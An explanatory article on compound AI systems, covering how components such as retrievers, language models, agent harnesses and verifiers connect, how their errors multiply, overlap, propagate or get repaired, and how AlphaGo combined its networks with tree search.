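# AI systems built from several learned components, and how their errors combine

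## Systems built from several learned components

Many AI systems combine parts that engineers built separately. A search engine that answers in full sentences uses one program to find documents and a language model to write an answer from them. A self-driving car uses some software to detect other road users and other software to plan a path around them. Every part makes mistakes, and a mistake in one part usually ends up in the input of another, so the reliability of the whole system depends on how the parts connect as well as on how good each one is. The common rule of thumb that error rates multiply holds for one arrangement, under assumptions that real systems often break. In other arrangements, errors cancel or a later part corrects them.

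### Models and compound systems

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes between "algorithm", "model" and "system", which everyday usage blurs. An *algorithm* is a set of mathematical rules for creating a model, such as the design of a neural network or backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's internal weights during training. A *model* is the resulting set of rules, which takes and returns data of specified forms. These rules usually come from training data, but they can also be written by hand, as in an old-fashioned expert system.

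A *component* is a part of a system with its own input and output. It may be a neural network, a search procedure, a retriever that looks things up in a database, or a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects another component's output. The *interface* is the form in which one component passes its result to the next. Suppose the image classifier in a car assigns a probability of 55% to "pedestrian" and 45% to "cyclist". If the interface is a single label, the planning software receives only "pedestrian", and the information that "cyclist" was almost as likely is lost. Passing the full probability distribution would let the planning software allow for both.

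A *compound AI system* is made of distinct components, at least one of them a learned model, that developers do not train all together in one routine. Schiestle and Imbrie's definition also requires every component to take inputs or produce outputs of a different form from those of the whole system. The training condition is the more useful of the two. Read strictly, the data condition would exclude a system that asks one model the same question ten times and keeps the most common answer, since each call has the same kind of input and output as the whole system. Yet Schiestle and Imbrie count repeated calls to a model as a typical ingredient of compound systems.

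The mixture-of-experts model is a test case for the distinction between a single model and a compound system. In this design, a gate sends each input to one or a few of several subnetworks, called "experts". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, observers argued over whether it was one model or eight. The answer depends on how the gate and the experts are trained. If a single training run shapes them together, each input makes one pass through one network, of which perhaps an eighth is active, and the result is a model. If developers train eight models separately and add an independent gate that picks among them or weights their outputs, the result is a compound system, though a user could not tell it from a single model.

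The difference still matters a great deal for the study of errors. *Joint training*, in which several components are trained together on the final task, lets each adapt to the others' mistakes. A gate trained alongside its experts can learn to steer legal questions away from an expert that is weak on law. A gate added afterwards can learn to do this only if its own training happens to teach it.

A diagram with several boxes can still describe a single model. The original transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has encoding, attention and feedforward parts, but it is one model because weights from a single training process connect them without a break. The definition also includes some very small systems. Schiestle and Imbrie count a person who rewords a question to get a better answer from a chatbot as the first component of a compound system.

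### Chains, parallel copies and loops

Engineers connect components in three basic ways. In a chain, or *pipeline*, each component takes the previous component's output as its input. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a language model access to documents outside its training data, is a small example. When a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long the refund period is, a retriever searches the shop's documents and returns, say, the three passages that match best. Ordinary code then adds those passages above the question, and the language model writes an answer from the combined text. If the passage that states the refund period ranked fourth, the model has to answer without it.

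In a parallel arrangement, several components work on the same task and a combiner merges their outputs. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses the example of a reading list. A designer prompts several copies of one language model to find references, each with a different topic in mind, and then takes the union or the intersection of the lists. The union keeps every reference that any copy produced, including made-up ones. The intersection keeps only the references that all the copies found, so it drops a good reference if even one copy missed it.

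One may well doubt whether copies of the same model have anything to add to each other. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan study this in a simplified mathematical model, in which a designer can steer each copy only roughly and each copy has limits on what it can produce. They prove that combining gives the designer nothing that a single well-prompted copy could not have given, unless it works in at least one of three ways:

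- The combined output lies outside what any copy is able to produce.
- The combined output has a wider mix of characteristics than the outputs that went into it.
- Outputs that each sit right at a limit of the model's abilities combine into one that sits inside the limits.

The theorem concerns the range of outputs within reach. A vote among copies might still make errors rarer without widening that range at all.

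In a loop, outputs return as inputs. The main example is the *agent*, a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools and reading the results. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for agents that write software. The program around the model sends it a request. The model replies with text or with calls to tools, such as a command to open a file. The program runs the tools, adds their results to the conversation and sends the next request. An agent fixing a failing test might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change another line. A bad edit in the third round is part of the input to every later round, along with the error message that exposes it.

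The program around the model is called a *harness*, and it can be very small. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python, consisting of a loop, one tool (the command line), a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps.

Large systems nest these arrangements. For example, an agent running in a loop may use a retrieval pipeline as one of its tools, and may also start several other agents in parallel and merge their reports.

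### From game programs to agent systems

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had three main parts: a policy network, which assigns a probability to each possible move; a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position; and a tree search, which explores sequences of moves. Building it took a specialist laboratory. Large language models later made compound systems much easier to build, because they can use whatever material a developer puts into the prompt without retraining, so anyone who could write a prompt and query a database could build one.

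The name caught on after Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) used it in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an article for the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. Their definition was looser than CSET's and covered any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. They cited a finding by colleagues at the software company Databricks that 60% of business applications of language models used some form of RAG and 30% used multi-step chains.

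Other examples come from research. AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for a coding problem, then filtered and scored them. AlphaGeometry paired a language model, which suggested constructions, with a symbolic engine that checked what followed from them. Google's launch score for its Gemini model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, came from a procedure that called the model 32 times per question and kept the most common answer if enough of the 32 agreed. That procedure scored 90.04%, against 83.7% for the same model with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples.

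Zaharia and colleagues gave several reasons to build such systems even as models keep improving. One is that combining components can improve results more than spending more on training, which they illustrated with invented figures. Suppose the best model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. Sampling many answers from the existing model and testing each one might reach 80%. Their other reasons had less to do with accuracy. A model's knowledge stops at its training data, while a retriever can fetch current documents and limit them to those a particular user has permission to read. A model's behavior is hard to guarantee, but developers can filter its outputs. And some users want a cheaper answer than the best model gives, while others would pay for a much more expensive one.

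By 2026 the typical advanced system was an agent with other components added to its loop. Among the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Gemini CLI has a router that chooses which model handles a request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a second language model that decides whether to approve actions. Hermes has a guard that can stop the agent from finishing before it has verified its work. OpenHands can use a language model to judge each finished run and decide whether to send the agent back to work.

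Sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that do part of the main agent's work, also spread quickly. Paixão and colleagues tracked five agents, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code had sub-agents in the earliest release they captured, from February 2025, and all five agents had them by March 2026. Whole agents have also become components. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably, and a system called Omnigent coordinates the harnesses of eleven vendors.

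Software teams now put checkers around agents in the same way. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) describes how a small Microsoft team built an agent for office work. On October 21, 2026, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) into the product's backend, about 135 each. Agents had written most of the code. Automated checks and agent reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on the riskier changes and on cases where checks or reviewers disagreed. At that rate, the automatic verifiers were doing most of the checking, so it matters a good deal whether they missed the same faults as the agents that wrote the code.

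### How large these systems are

Lines of code are the easiest measure to find. GitHub rewrote the runtime of its Copilot agent in 2026, and *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts the new version at about 800,000 lines in the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives a figure of over 800,000 and reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months, with one engineer driving most of the work. The team replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases along the way, which is only possible when the interfaces between components stay stable. Codex is larger, at about 1.1 million lines in July 2026 by Barbaste and colleagues' count.

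These figures are a poor guide to how well a system performs, or to the number of places where a learned component can go wrong. Roughly three-fifths of the code in one harness, OpenCode, consists of apps and other clients that people and programs use to reach the agent. In spring 2026, mini-SWE-agent's developers reported that it scored at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues on GitHub. The scores for three much bigger systems were 77.6% (OpenHands), 72.7% (Claude Code) and 69.1% (Codex). The systems ran on different models, so comparing their scores does not isolate what the extra code contributes. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the extra code serves safety, user experience and extensibility.

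Barbaste and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Lin and colleagues, who started from a similarly bare agent and let an automatic process add parts to it. When Lin and colleagues tested the parts separately, tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools) accounted for the improvement, while the instructions in the system prompt alone did not. Some components evidently improve the agent, but the line count does not show which ones.

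The number of model calls in a task is a more useful measure for understanding how errors combine, since a model can make or notice a mistake at each call. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyzed a sample of GitHub Copilot activity from June 2026 with 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to language models, or about 58 calls per session. There was close to one tool execution for every call. In *TraceLab* (2026), a separate study of coding agents, sessions averaged more than nine user requests of around eight steps each, or roughly 70 steps per session. In the longest one percent of sessions, users made 137 requests or more.

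A harness can also be gauged by the text it sends to its model. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request from 1,886 releases of five coding agents. In the latest Claude Code release they captured, the request was 74,078 characters long, of which 57,346 defined the agent's 20 tools. The user's own sentence made up 0.03%. Between the first and last releases in the study, requests grew 7.8-fold in Codex, 4.5-fold in Qwen Code, 2.3-fold in Claude Code and 1.4-fold in Gemini CLI, while OpenCode's shrank by almost a quarter. Claude Code's requests grew unevenly. Its developers once replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for looking them up, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380, and put the definitions back a day later.

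### Components that disappear into a model

Some developers add components, while others train a model so that it no longer needs them. The best-known case of such training began with a prompting technique. Researchers at Google found that language models did better on some problems when the prompt led them to reason step by step, which is known as chain-of-thought prompting. It works because a language model produces text one piece at a time, each based on the text before it, so the model predicts the final answer from the intermediate steps as well as from the question. The system had two components, the model and a person or template that reworded the question.

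In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a model called o1 to work step by step. The rewording component was no longer necessary. By the end of that year DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had announced reasoning models of their own. The steps now take place inside the model, where an early error can still cause errors in all the later steps.

Schiestle and Imbrie give more examples of merged components. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, merged the policy and value networks into one but kept the tree search around it. A system called OneGen uses a single model for both steps of a RAG pipeline, finding the documents and writing the answer, though Schiestle and Imbrie concede that nobody has yet shown it to be widely used. Absorption can also be partial. Cohere trained its Command R language models to work with retrieved documents but left the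 retriever as a separate component. Developers of driving and speech systems have also built merged models.

Developers can sometimes choose at the outset between a single model and a compound system that does the same job. For example, a car maker can detect objects from camera, radar and laser data by training a network for each sensor and combining their predictions, or by training one network on all the signals together. Schiestle and Imbrie suggest that the single model may be more efficient and the compound system easier to extend, for instance when a new sensor is added.

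They arrange both trends in a matrix with four cells, according to where an advance starts and what it leads to.

| | Leads to a new model | Leads to a new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Advance in a model** | Model-to-model: recurrent networks to transformers | Model-to-system: language models to prompt engineering and RAG |
| **Advance in a system** | System-to-model: chain-of-thought prompting to o1 | System-to-system: RAG to GraphRAG |

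Advances that feed into systems, shown in the right-hand column, tend to add components. GraphRAG replaced the usual document search with one that follows a graph of linked facts, and a later design, HybridRAG, runs both. Astute RAG adds a stage in which the model writes an extra document from what it learned in training, so that the system can compare it with the retrieved documents. Components disappear in the system-to-model cell. Schiestle and Imbrie argue that this cell completes a loop. Progress in models feeds both models and systems, but without this cell, progress in systems would feed only more systems. The cell lets the next model learn from a useful system and then become a component in new ones.

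The matrix sorts examples without counting them, so it cannot show which trend is stronger, but it does explain why the number of components both rises and falls. The reasoning models absorbed a component that existed to improve the model's own performance, which was the first of Zaharia and colleagues' reasons for building compound systems. Their other reasons are harder to eliminate through training. A model that finished training last month cannot have learned this morning's documents, and an output filter is much less useful if it is part of the model it filters.

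A model that absorbs another component can itself become a component of a larger system. Early releases of Codex, for example, ran by default on o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same line as o1 that had absorbed one component and now worked inside a loop with tools. Each merger makes errors harder to trace. An engineer can inspect the passages a separate retriever returns and count how often the right one is missing. Once retrieval happens inside a larger model, that error rate is much harder to measure separately.

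## How component errors add up, multiply or cancel

An engineer can calculate how often a system fails from how often each component fails, but the formula depends on how the components connect. A few simple models cover most cases.

### The product rule

Suppose a company pays its invoices with a pipeline of four components. The first reads the text of the scanned page, the second picks out the amount due, the third matches the invoice to an order, and the fourth enters the payment. Each gets 90% of its inputs right, and a mistake anywhere spoils the payment. Of 1,000 invoices, the first component reads 900 correctly. The second gets 90% of those right, which leaves 810. After the matching step, 729 are still correct, and about 656 are paid correctly. The system's success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561, or 65.6%.

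This is the *product rule*: if every component must succeed and failures are independent, the system's success rate is the product of the components' success rates. It follows from a basic fact about probability. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one, times the chance of the other given that the first has happened. For four components this gives

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

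where P(1) is the chance that component 1 succeeds, and so on. The equation is exact for any system in which all four must succeed. Independence means that each component succeeds equally often whatever the others did, so the "given" conditions drop out and only the four plain success rates remain.

A weaker assumption than independence is often enough. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that each step succeeds with probability at least q when every earlier step was correct. All n steps then succeed with probability at least qⁿ, even if they are not independent. This fits how engineers usually test a component, by feeding it correct inputs and counting its mistakes. The test inputs have to resemble the ones the component receives in use.

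The rule comes from wartime missile development. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed despite high-quality parts, exploding on the launching pad or falling into the English Channel. Robert Lusser, a mathematician brought in as a consultant, derived the product law to explain why. Engineers sometimes call the formula "Lusser's law", but the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) traces the theory to Eric Pieruschka.

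Reliability engineers now call this arrangement the series model, by analogy with a series circuit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the model's conditions in *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*: the parts fail independently, the first failure brings down the system, and nobody repairs anything. Hardware reliability depends on hours in service, because a burnt-out valve stays burnt out. A learned component such as a text reader can misread one invoice and read the next one perfectly, so its success rate is measured per input.

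### What adds and what multiplies

In a chain like the invoice pipeline, success rates multiply. Four components that each succeed 90% of the time give the pipeline a success rate of 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, and so an error rate of 34.4%. People often say that the error rates multiply, but multiplying four error rates of 10% gives 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000, which would mean the pipeline failed a thousandth as often as any one of its parts.

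Small error rates in a chain roughly add. Four components that each fail independently 1% of the time have a combined error rate of 3.94%, close to the sum of 4%. The sum is slightly high because it counts an input twice if two components fail on it. At 10% each, the gap is larger, with a sum of 40% and a combined rate of 34.4%. The sum is an upper bound even if the failures are not independent, but it is uninformative once it reaches 100%.

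*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research team of the software company Lyzr, applies the product rule to language-model workflows with independent errors. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90.4% of 10-step tasks, 36.6% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. Adding error rates also gives a quick estimate of how reliable each step must be. For a chain to complete 100 steps 95% of the time, the steps' error rates can total only about 5%, or 0.05% each.

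Error rates multiply when independent components work in parallel and the system fails only if all of them fail. For example, four image classifiers might screen the same medical scan, with a doctor looking more closely if any of them flags it. If each classifier independently misses 10% of tumors, all four miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of tumors.

The same four classifiers also raise false alarms. Suppose each one flags 10% of healthy scans. A healthy scan avoids a false alarm only if none of the four flags it. This is a chain condition, so the product rule applies: 65.6% of healthy scans pass, and the other 34.4% of healthy patients get an unnecessary second look. The arrangement's two error rates therefore follow opposite formulas. Requiring all four classifiers to flag a scan before calling the doctor would swap the rates, with false alarms falling to one in 10,000 and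 missed tumors rising to 34.4%.

Between these extremes are systems that need some minimum number of working parts. NIST calls this the "r out of n" model and computes it by adding up the probabilities of every combination that is good enough. For four independent components at 90%, the requirement makes an enormous difference:

| Components that must succeed | System success rate |
|---|---|
| All 4 | 65.61% |
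| At least 3 | 94.77% |
| At least 2 | 99.63% |
| At least 1 | 99.99% |

The lower rows assume that the system can use whichever components succeed. A tumor alarm can do this because one working detector is enough. But if a system produces four different answers to a legal question and one is right, someone or something still has to identify the right one.

Engineers can often analyze a system that combines chains and backups by replacing each block with a single equivalent component. In a chain of two components with success rates of 99% and 80%, adding an independent, equally reliable backup for the weaker one raises that block's success rate to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, and the system's from 79% to 95%. Adding a backup for the stronger one instead raises the system's success rate only to 80%. NIST notes that this method does not work for every system, and that some complicated ones need a more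 formal analysis.

Reliability also depends on whether the backup copies each component or the whole chain. Suppose a chain has two components that each succeed 90% of the time. Running the whole chain twice gives at least one fully correct run 96.4% of the time. Backing up each component separately raises this to 98.0%, because a good result from one attempt can combine with a good result from the other. Liu and colleagues prove that this advantage holds for any number of attempts above one, if the attempts and components are independent. The system needs some way of recognizing a good intermediate result to gain this advantage.

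### When failures overlap

Component failures are rarely independent in practice. A blurred invoice, for example, is hard to read and hard to match to an order. Two components trained on the same data may also fail on the same inputs.

When two components in a chain each succeed on 90% of inputs, the chain's success rate depends on how much their failures overlap. The chain succeeds on 90% of inputs if both components fail on exactly the same ones, and on 80% if they never fail on the same input. Every other pattern of overlap gives a rate between these limits, and independent failures give 81%, close to the lower one. For a chain of any length, the upper limit is the success rate of the worst component. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the error rates, or zero if that sum is more than 100%. These limits, known as the Fréchet inequalities, hold whatever the cause of the overlap.

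The same overlap affects a parallel system very differently. The table below shows both arrangements for four components that each fail 10% of the time. In the third row, 5% of inputs are so hard that every component fails on them, and the components' other failures are independent.

| How the failures overlap | Chain: all four succeed | Parallel: all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 60% | 0% |
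| Independent | 65.6% | 0.01% |
| Half of each component's failures on shared hard inputs | 76.5% | 5% |
| Always on the same inputs | 90% | 10% |

*Correlated errors*, which occur together more often than chance would predict, help the chain because more of the failures fall on the same inputs, leaving more of the other inputs intact. They harm the parallel system. If half of the failures are shared, total failure is about 500 times more common than it would be if the components failed independently. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence will usually overestimate a chain's failure rate somewhat, but may greatly underestimate the failure rate of a set of backups.

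Repeated calls to one language model can succeed far less often than they would if their errors were independent. Liu and colleagues ran eight reasoning models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems and counted an attempt as a success only if both answers were correct. On average, 8.2% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt at every pair had the same 8.2% chance of success, 32 attempts would have produced at least one success for more than 90% of pairs. On average, the models succeeded at least once on only 33.3% of pairs, even though seven of them had 128 attempts. Differences among the models and changes in the sampling settings may explain some of the gap. Most of it is most likely due to pairs that are far too hard for a given model, which fails on them repeatedly.

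Patel and colleagues justify their assumption of independence by giving each call a different random seed and a different temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are. These settings change the wording and the line of reasoning, but a model that can't answer a question will fail it under every seed. Their system also spreads calls across models from different developers, which should do more to make the errors independent. The errors of two components that each score 90% on separate test sets could overlap to any degree, so to measure the overlap an engineer has to run both on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

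### Errors that a component inherits

Errors in a chain also depend on each other because a component that receives a bad input will often produce a bad output. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *primary errors*, which a component makes by itself, from *propagated errors*, which a bad input triggers.

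The product rule needs each component's success rate on correct inputs. Using rates from live operation instead can badly distort the result. Suppose the company measures its invoice components in live operation, where bad inputs always lead to bad outputs. The text reader still scores 90%, but the next component appears to score 81%, because its record includes the text reader's mistakes. The last two appear to score 72.9% and 65.6%. Multiplying these four figures gives a system success rate of about 35%, when the true rate is 65.6%, because the calculation counts the text reader's errors four times.

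Logs of real systems seldom record whether an error is primary or propagated, and an upstream error makes a downstream one more likely but not certain. Pan and colleagues therefore use the times at which errors occur to estimate how many are propagated. In their model, a component makes its own errors at a constant rate, and each upstream error adds to its total error rate by an amount that fades as new data arrive. They tested the method on simulated data with two upstream components, each producing 0.2 errors per unit of time, and one downstream component producing 0.5 errors of its own. Each upstream error triggered an average of 0.3 downstream errors. Those settings imply a downstream total of 0.62 errors per unit of time, about a fifth of them propagated. From the timing alone, the standard version of the method estimated the downstream component's own rate at 0.48, against a true value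 of 0.5, and the number of errors triggered by each upstream error at about 0.29, against 0.3. The test favored the method because the simulated data followed the same equations as the model.

### Errors of size and the gain of each stage

So far we have treated every output as either right or wrong. But many components produce quantities, such as a distance or a price forecast, and their errors vary in size. A forecast that is off by 1% may do no harm, depending on how the next component uses it.

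The *gain* of a component is the factor by which it enlarges or shrinks an error already present in its input. For example, a component that converts an object's direction into a position turns a one-degree error in direction into a position error of about 17 centimeters if the object is 10 meters away, and about 1.7 meters if it is 100 meters away. The gain is ten times larger for the distant object, so a component's gain can vary with its input. A component that averages four sensor readings has a gain of one quarter for an error in any single reading.

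To find the error of a whole chain, follow it stage by stage. Each stage passes on the error it received, multiplied by its gain, and adds an error of its own. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the largest errors that three stages add, and g₂ and g₃ the largest gains of the second and third stages. If the input to the chain is exact, the error after each stage is at most

- d₁ after stage 1,
- d₂ + g₂d₁ after stage 2,
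- d₃ + g₃d₂ + g₃g₂d₁ after stage 3.

In longer chains, the final error is at most the sum of each stage's own error multiplied by the gains of all later stages.

Suppose each stage adds an error of 1. Over three stages, the limit grows from 1 to 3 to 7 if every gain is 2, and from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 if every gain is 0.5. If every gain is 1, the errors add up to 3. After ten stages, the limit is 1,023 with gains of 2, 10 with gains of 1, and just under 2 with gains of 0.5. With gains of 0.5, the limit never reaches 2, however long the chain is, because each stage halves the error passed to it.

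Gains also determine which component is most worth improving. With gains of 2, the first stage accounts for 4 of the 7 units, so halving its own error lowers the limit to 5, while halving the last stage's error lowers it only to 6.5. With gains of 0.5, the last stage matters most, so halving its error lowers the limit from 1.75 to 1.25, while halving the first stage's error lowers it only to 1.625.

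These figures are worst cases, in which every error has the same sign. Errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose the first stage is too high by 1. The second stage doubles that error to 2 but is itself too low by 1, so it passes on an error of 1. The third stage does the same, leaving a final error of 1 instead of the worst-case 7. If the three errors are independent, average out to zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of 1, the typical final error is the square root of 1² + 2² + 4², or about 4.6. A shared bias, such as a tendency in every stage to overestimate, prevents this cancellation and moves the total back toward 7.

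By contrast, an interface that passes only a single label can either remove an upstream error or amplify it. The classifier described earlier assigned 55% to "pedestrian" and 45% to "cyclist". If an upstream error shifts the first figure to 52%, the label doesn't change and the error goes no further. If the figure shifts to 49%, the planning software receives "cyclist" instead. The gain is therefore zero almost everywhere and very large at the boundary between labels. Hard decisions can remove small errors, which is why digital circuits tolerate a little electrical noise, but near the boundary they can turn a small error into a wrong label that later stages cannot easily detect.

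### Systems that repair their errors

The product rule doesn't account for recovery, because it treats a failure at any point as a failure of the whole system. Many systems can correct earlier errors. For example, an agent that breaks a program in one step may read the error message and fix the program in the next.

The simplest model of repair has two states, correct and wrong. At each step, a correct state goes wrong with probability e, and a wrong state returns to correct with probability r. If a share A of runs is correct now, the share correct after one more step is

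(1 − e) × A + r × (1 − A)

The share stops changing when as many runs go wrong as recover, that is, when e × A = r × (1 − A). Solving for A gives r/(e + r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, about 95% of runs are correct at any time, or about 952 out of 1,000. In each step, between nine and ten of these go wrong, and the same number of the 48 wrong runs recover. A run stays correct for 100 steps on average and then stays wrong for five, so it is correct for 100 steps out of every 105. Without repair, only 37% of runs would still be correct after 100 steps.

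The ratio between the two rates determines the final share of correct runs. If r is only 0.01, equal to e, that share falls toward 50%. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the final level by 1 − e − r. In the example with r = 0.2, that factor is 0.79, so even if every run started out wrong, 86% would be correct after ten steps.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested this formula on language models that revise their own answers. They asked eight models the same question repeatedly, showing each model only its latest answer. They used a single round of revision to estimate how often a model kept a correct answer (1 − e in the notation above) and how often it fixed a wrong one (r), then predicted accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched measured accuracy on tests that included mathematics,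 programming and general knowledge. Accuracy converged to the same final level when they set the starting accuracy artificially high or low, as the formula implies.

Yang and colleagues call this final level an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy, and in each round it gets 10% of its correct answers wrong and fixes 30% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy will fall toward 75%, so it is best to keep the first answer. When the researchers added a perfect checker that protected every correct answer, e became zero and accuracy rose toward 100%. Their experiments used models from 2024 and earlier and relied on self-review without outside feedback, so the rates they measured are weak evidence about current agents, which can run tests. The formula does not depend on where the repairs come from.

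This result assumes constant rates. Real errors may become harder to fix as later work builds on them, so the repair rate r may fall over time. Some errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person, can't be repaired at all, so a run has to avoid them entirely. In the example with e = 0.01, 95% of runs are correct at the end, but only 37% get through all 100 steps without an error.

A system can also check each result before passing it on, and retry if the check rejects it. Liu and colleagues show that extra retries make a step less likely to run out of attempts, but do not reduce the share of accepted results that are wrong. If 1% of accepted results are wrong at each of 100 steps, unlimited retries still guarantee only a 37% chance of success. A system that can repair errors later may do better.

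### Applying the models to a real system

The shop chatbot from the previous section looks up the refund period and then writes an answer. If its retriever finds the right passage 90% of the time, and its language model then answers correctly 95% of the time, the product rule gives 85.5%. That is the chatbot's total accuracy only if every part must succeed. When the passage is missing, the model may still guess a common refund period and be right, say, 30% of the time, because many shops have the same one. That adds 3 percentage points and brings the total to 88.5%.

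Errors in different components can be correlated. For example, when a customer misspells a product's name, both the retriever and the language model may make errors. This overlap does little damage in the basic pipeline, but it matters a great deal if the shop adds another retriever as a backup, because the backup is useful only on questions that the original retriever gets wrong. How much the backup helps depends on its success rate on those questions, which may be far below its overall score.

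The gains depend on how the system uses the answer. If the chatbot works out the last day for a return, a one-day error in the delivery date moves the deadline by one day, which is a gain of 1. If it then approves or refuses the refund, the same error makes no difference to most customers but changes the decision for those near the deadline.

The final question is how often the system repairs its errors and how often it spoils correct results. If a customer objects to a wrong answer, the chatbot can check the passage again, but a refund that has already gone out is much harder to reverse. An engineer can measure both rates by starting the chatbot from intermediate results with known errors and counting the recoveries, then starting it from correct ones and counting the new mistakes. Pan and colleagues did something similar with a simulated car, injecting errors into its object detectors and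 logging the errors there and at the next stage. They still had to estimate which of the later errors came from the detectors.

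## How AlphaGo combined networks and search

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional player in an even game on the full-sized board. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported how accurate each network was and how much the program's strength changed when they removed or replaced components. These results make AlphaGo a good case for comparing the errors of the parts with those of the whole.

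In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo used a policy network to limit the moves it considered. It also estimated who was winning partway through a line, so it didn't have to explore every continuation.

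### Training the four learned components

The first component was a 13-layer policy network. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an internet Go server. The training was supervised, with the human's move as the correct answer, and it raised the probability that the network gave to that move. On positions held back from training, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group.

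The second component, the rollout policy, did the same job with a simple formula that scored moves by the small patterns of stones around them. It matched expert moves only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo used it for *rollouts*, in which the program quickly plays a game to the end to see who wins. The 24.2% may be a misprint. In wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a listener's notes on a June 2016 talk by AlphaGo's lead programmer, Aja Huang, record a correction to 30%.

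The third component was a second policy network, which started as a copy of the first. It then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. DeepMind drew the opponents at random from a pool of past versions so that the network would not learn to beat only its latest version. After this reinforcement learning, the network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

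The fourth component, the value network, predicted a game's result from a board position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games and took a single position from each. In each game, the supervised network played the opening moves, the program made one move at random, and the reinforcement-learned network played both sides to the end. DeepMind trained the value network on the position just after the random move, which brought its error to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on test positions.

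These components were trained in a chain, although AlphaGo did not run them as a chain during play. The reinforcement-learned network started from the supervised network, and the value network was trained on the reinforcement-learned network's games. The value network therefore learned to predict who would win if the reinforcement-learned network played both sides. If that network regularly missed a certain kind of attack, a value network that fitted its training data perfectly would still misjudge the positions where the attack worked.

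### One simulation, step by step

The tree search connected the components. It built a tree of possible continuations from the current position by running many simulations, each of which went down one path in the tree and returned with an evaluation. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program stored three numbers:

- P(s, a), the probability that the policy network gave the move
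- N(s, a), the number of simulations that had tried it
- Q(s, a), the average evaluation from those simulations, where +1 is a certain win for the player making the move and −1 is a certain loss

In the *selection* step, the simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a). The second term is an exploration bonus:

u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

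The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, controls how much the search explores. Suppose the program has run 100 simulations through a position. Move A has a probability of 0.40, 60 visits and an average evaluation of 0.10. Its bonus is 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61, or 0.33, so its total is 0.43. Move B has a probability of 0.05, four visits and an average evaluation of 0. Its bonus is 5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.50, so its total is also 0.50 and the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays at 0, the extra visit lowers its total to 0.42, and the search returns to A.

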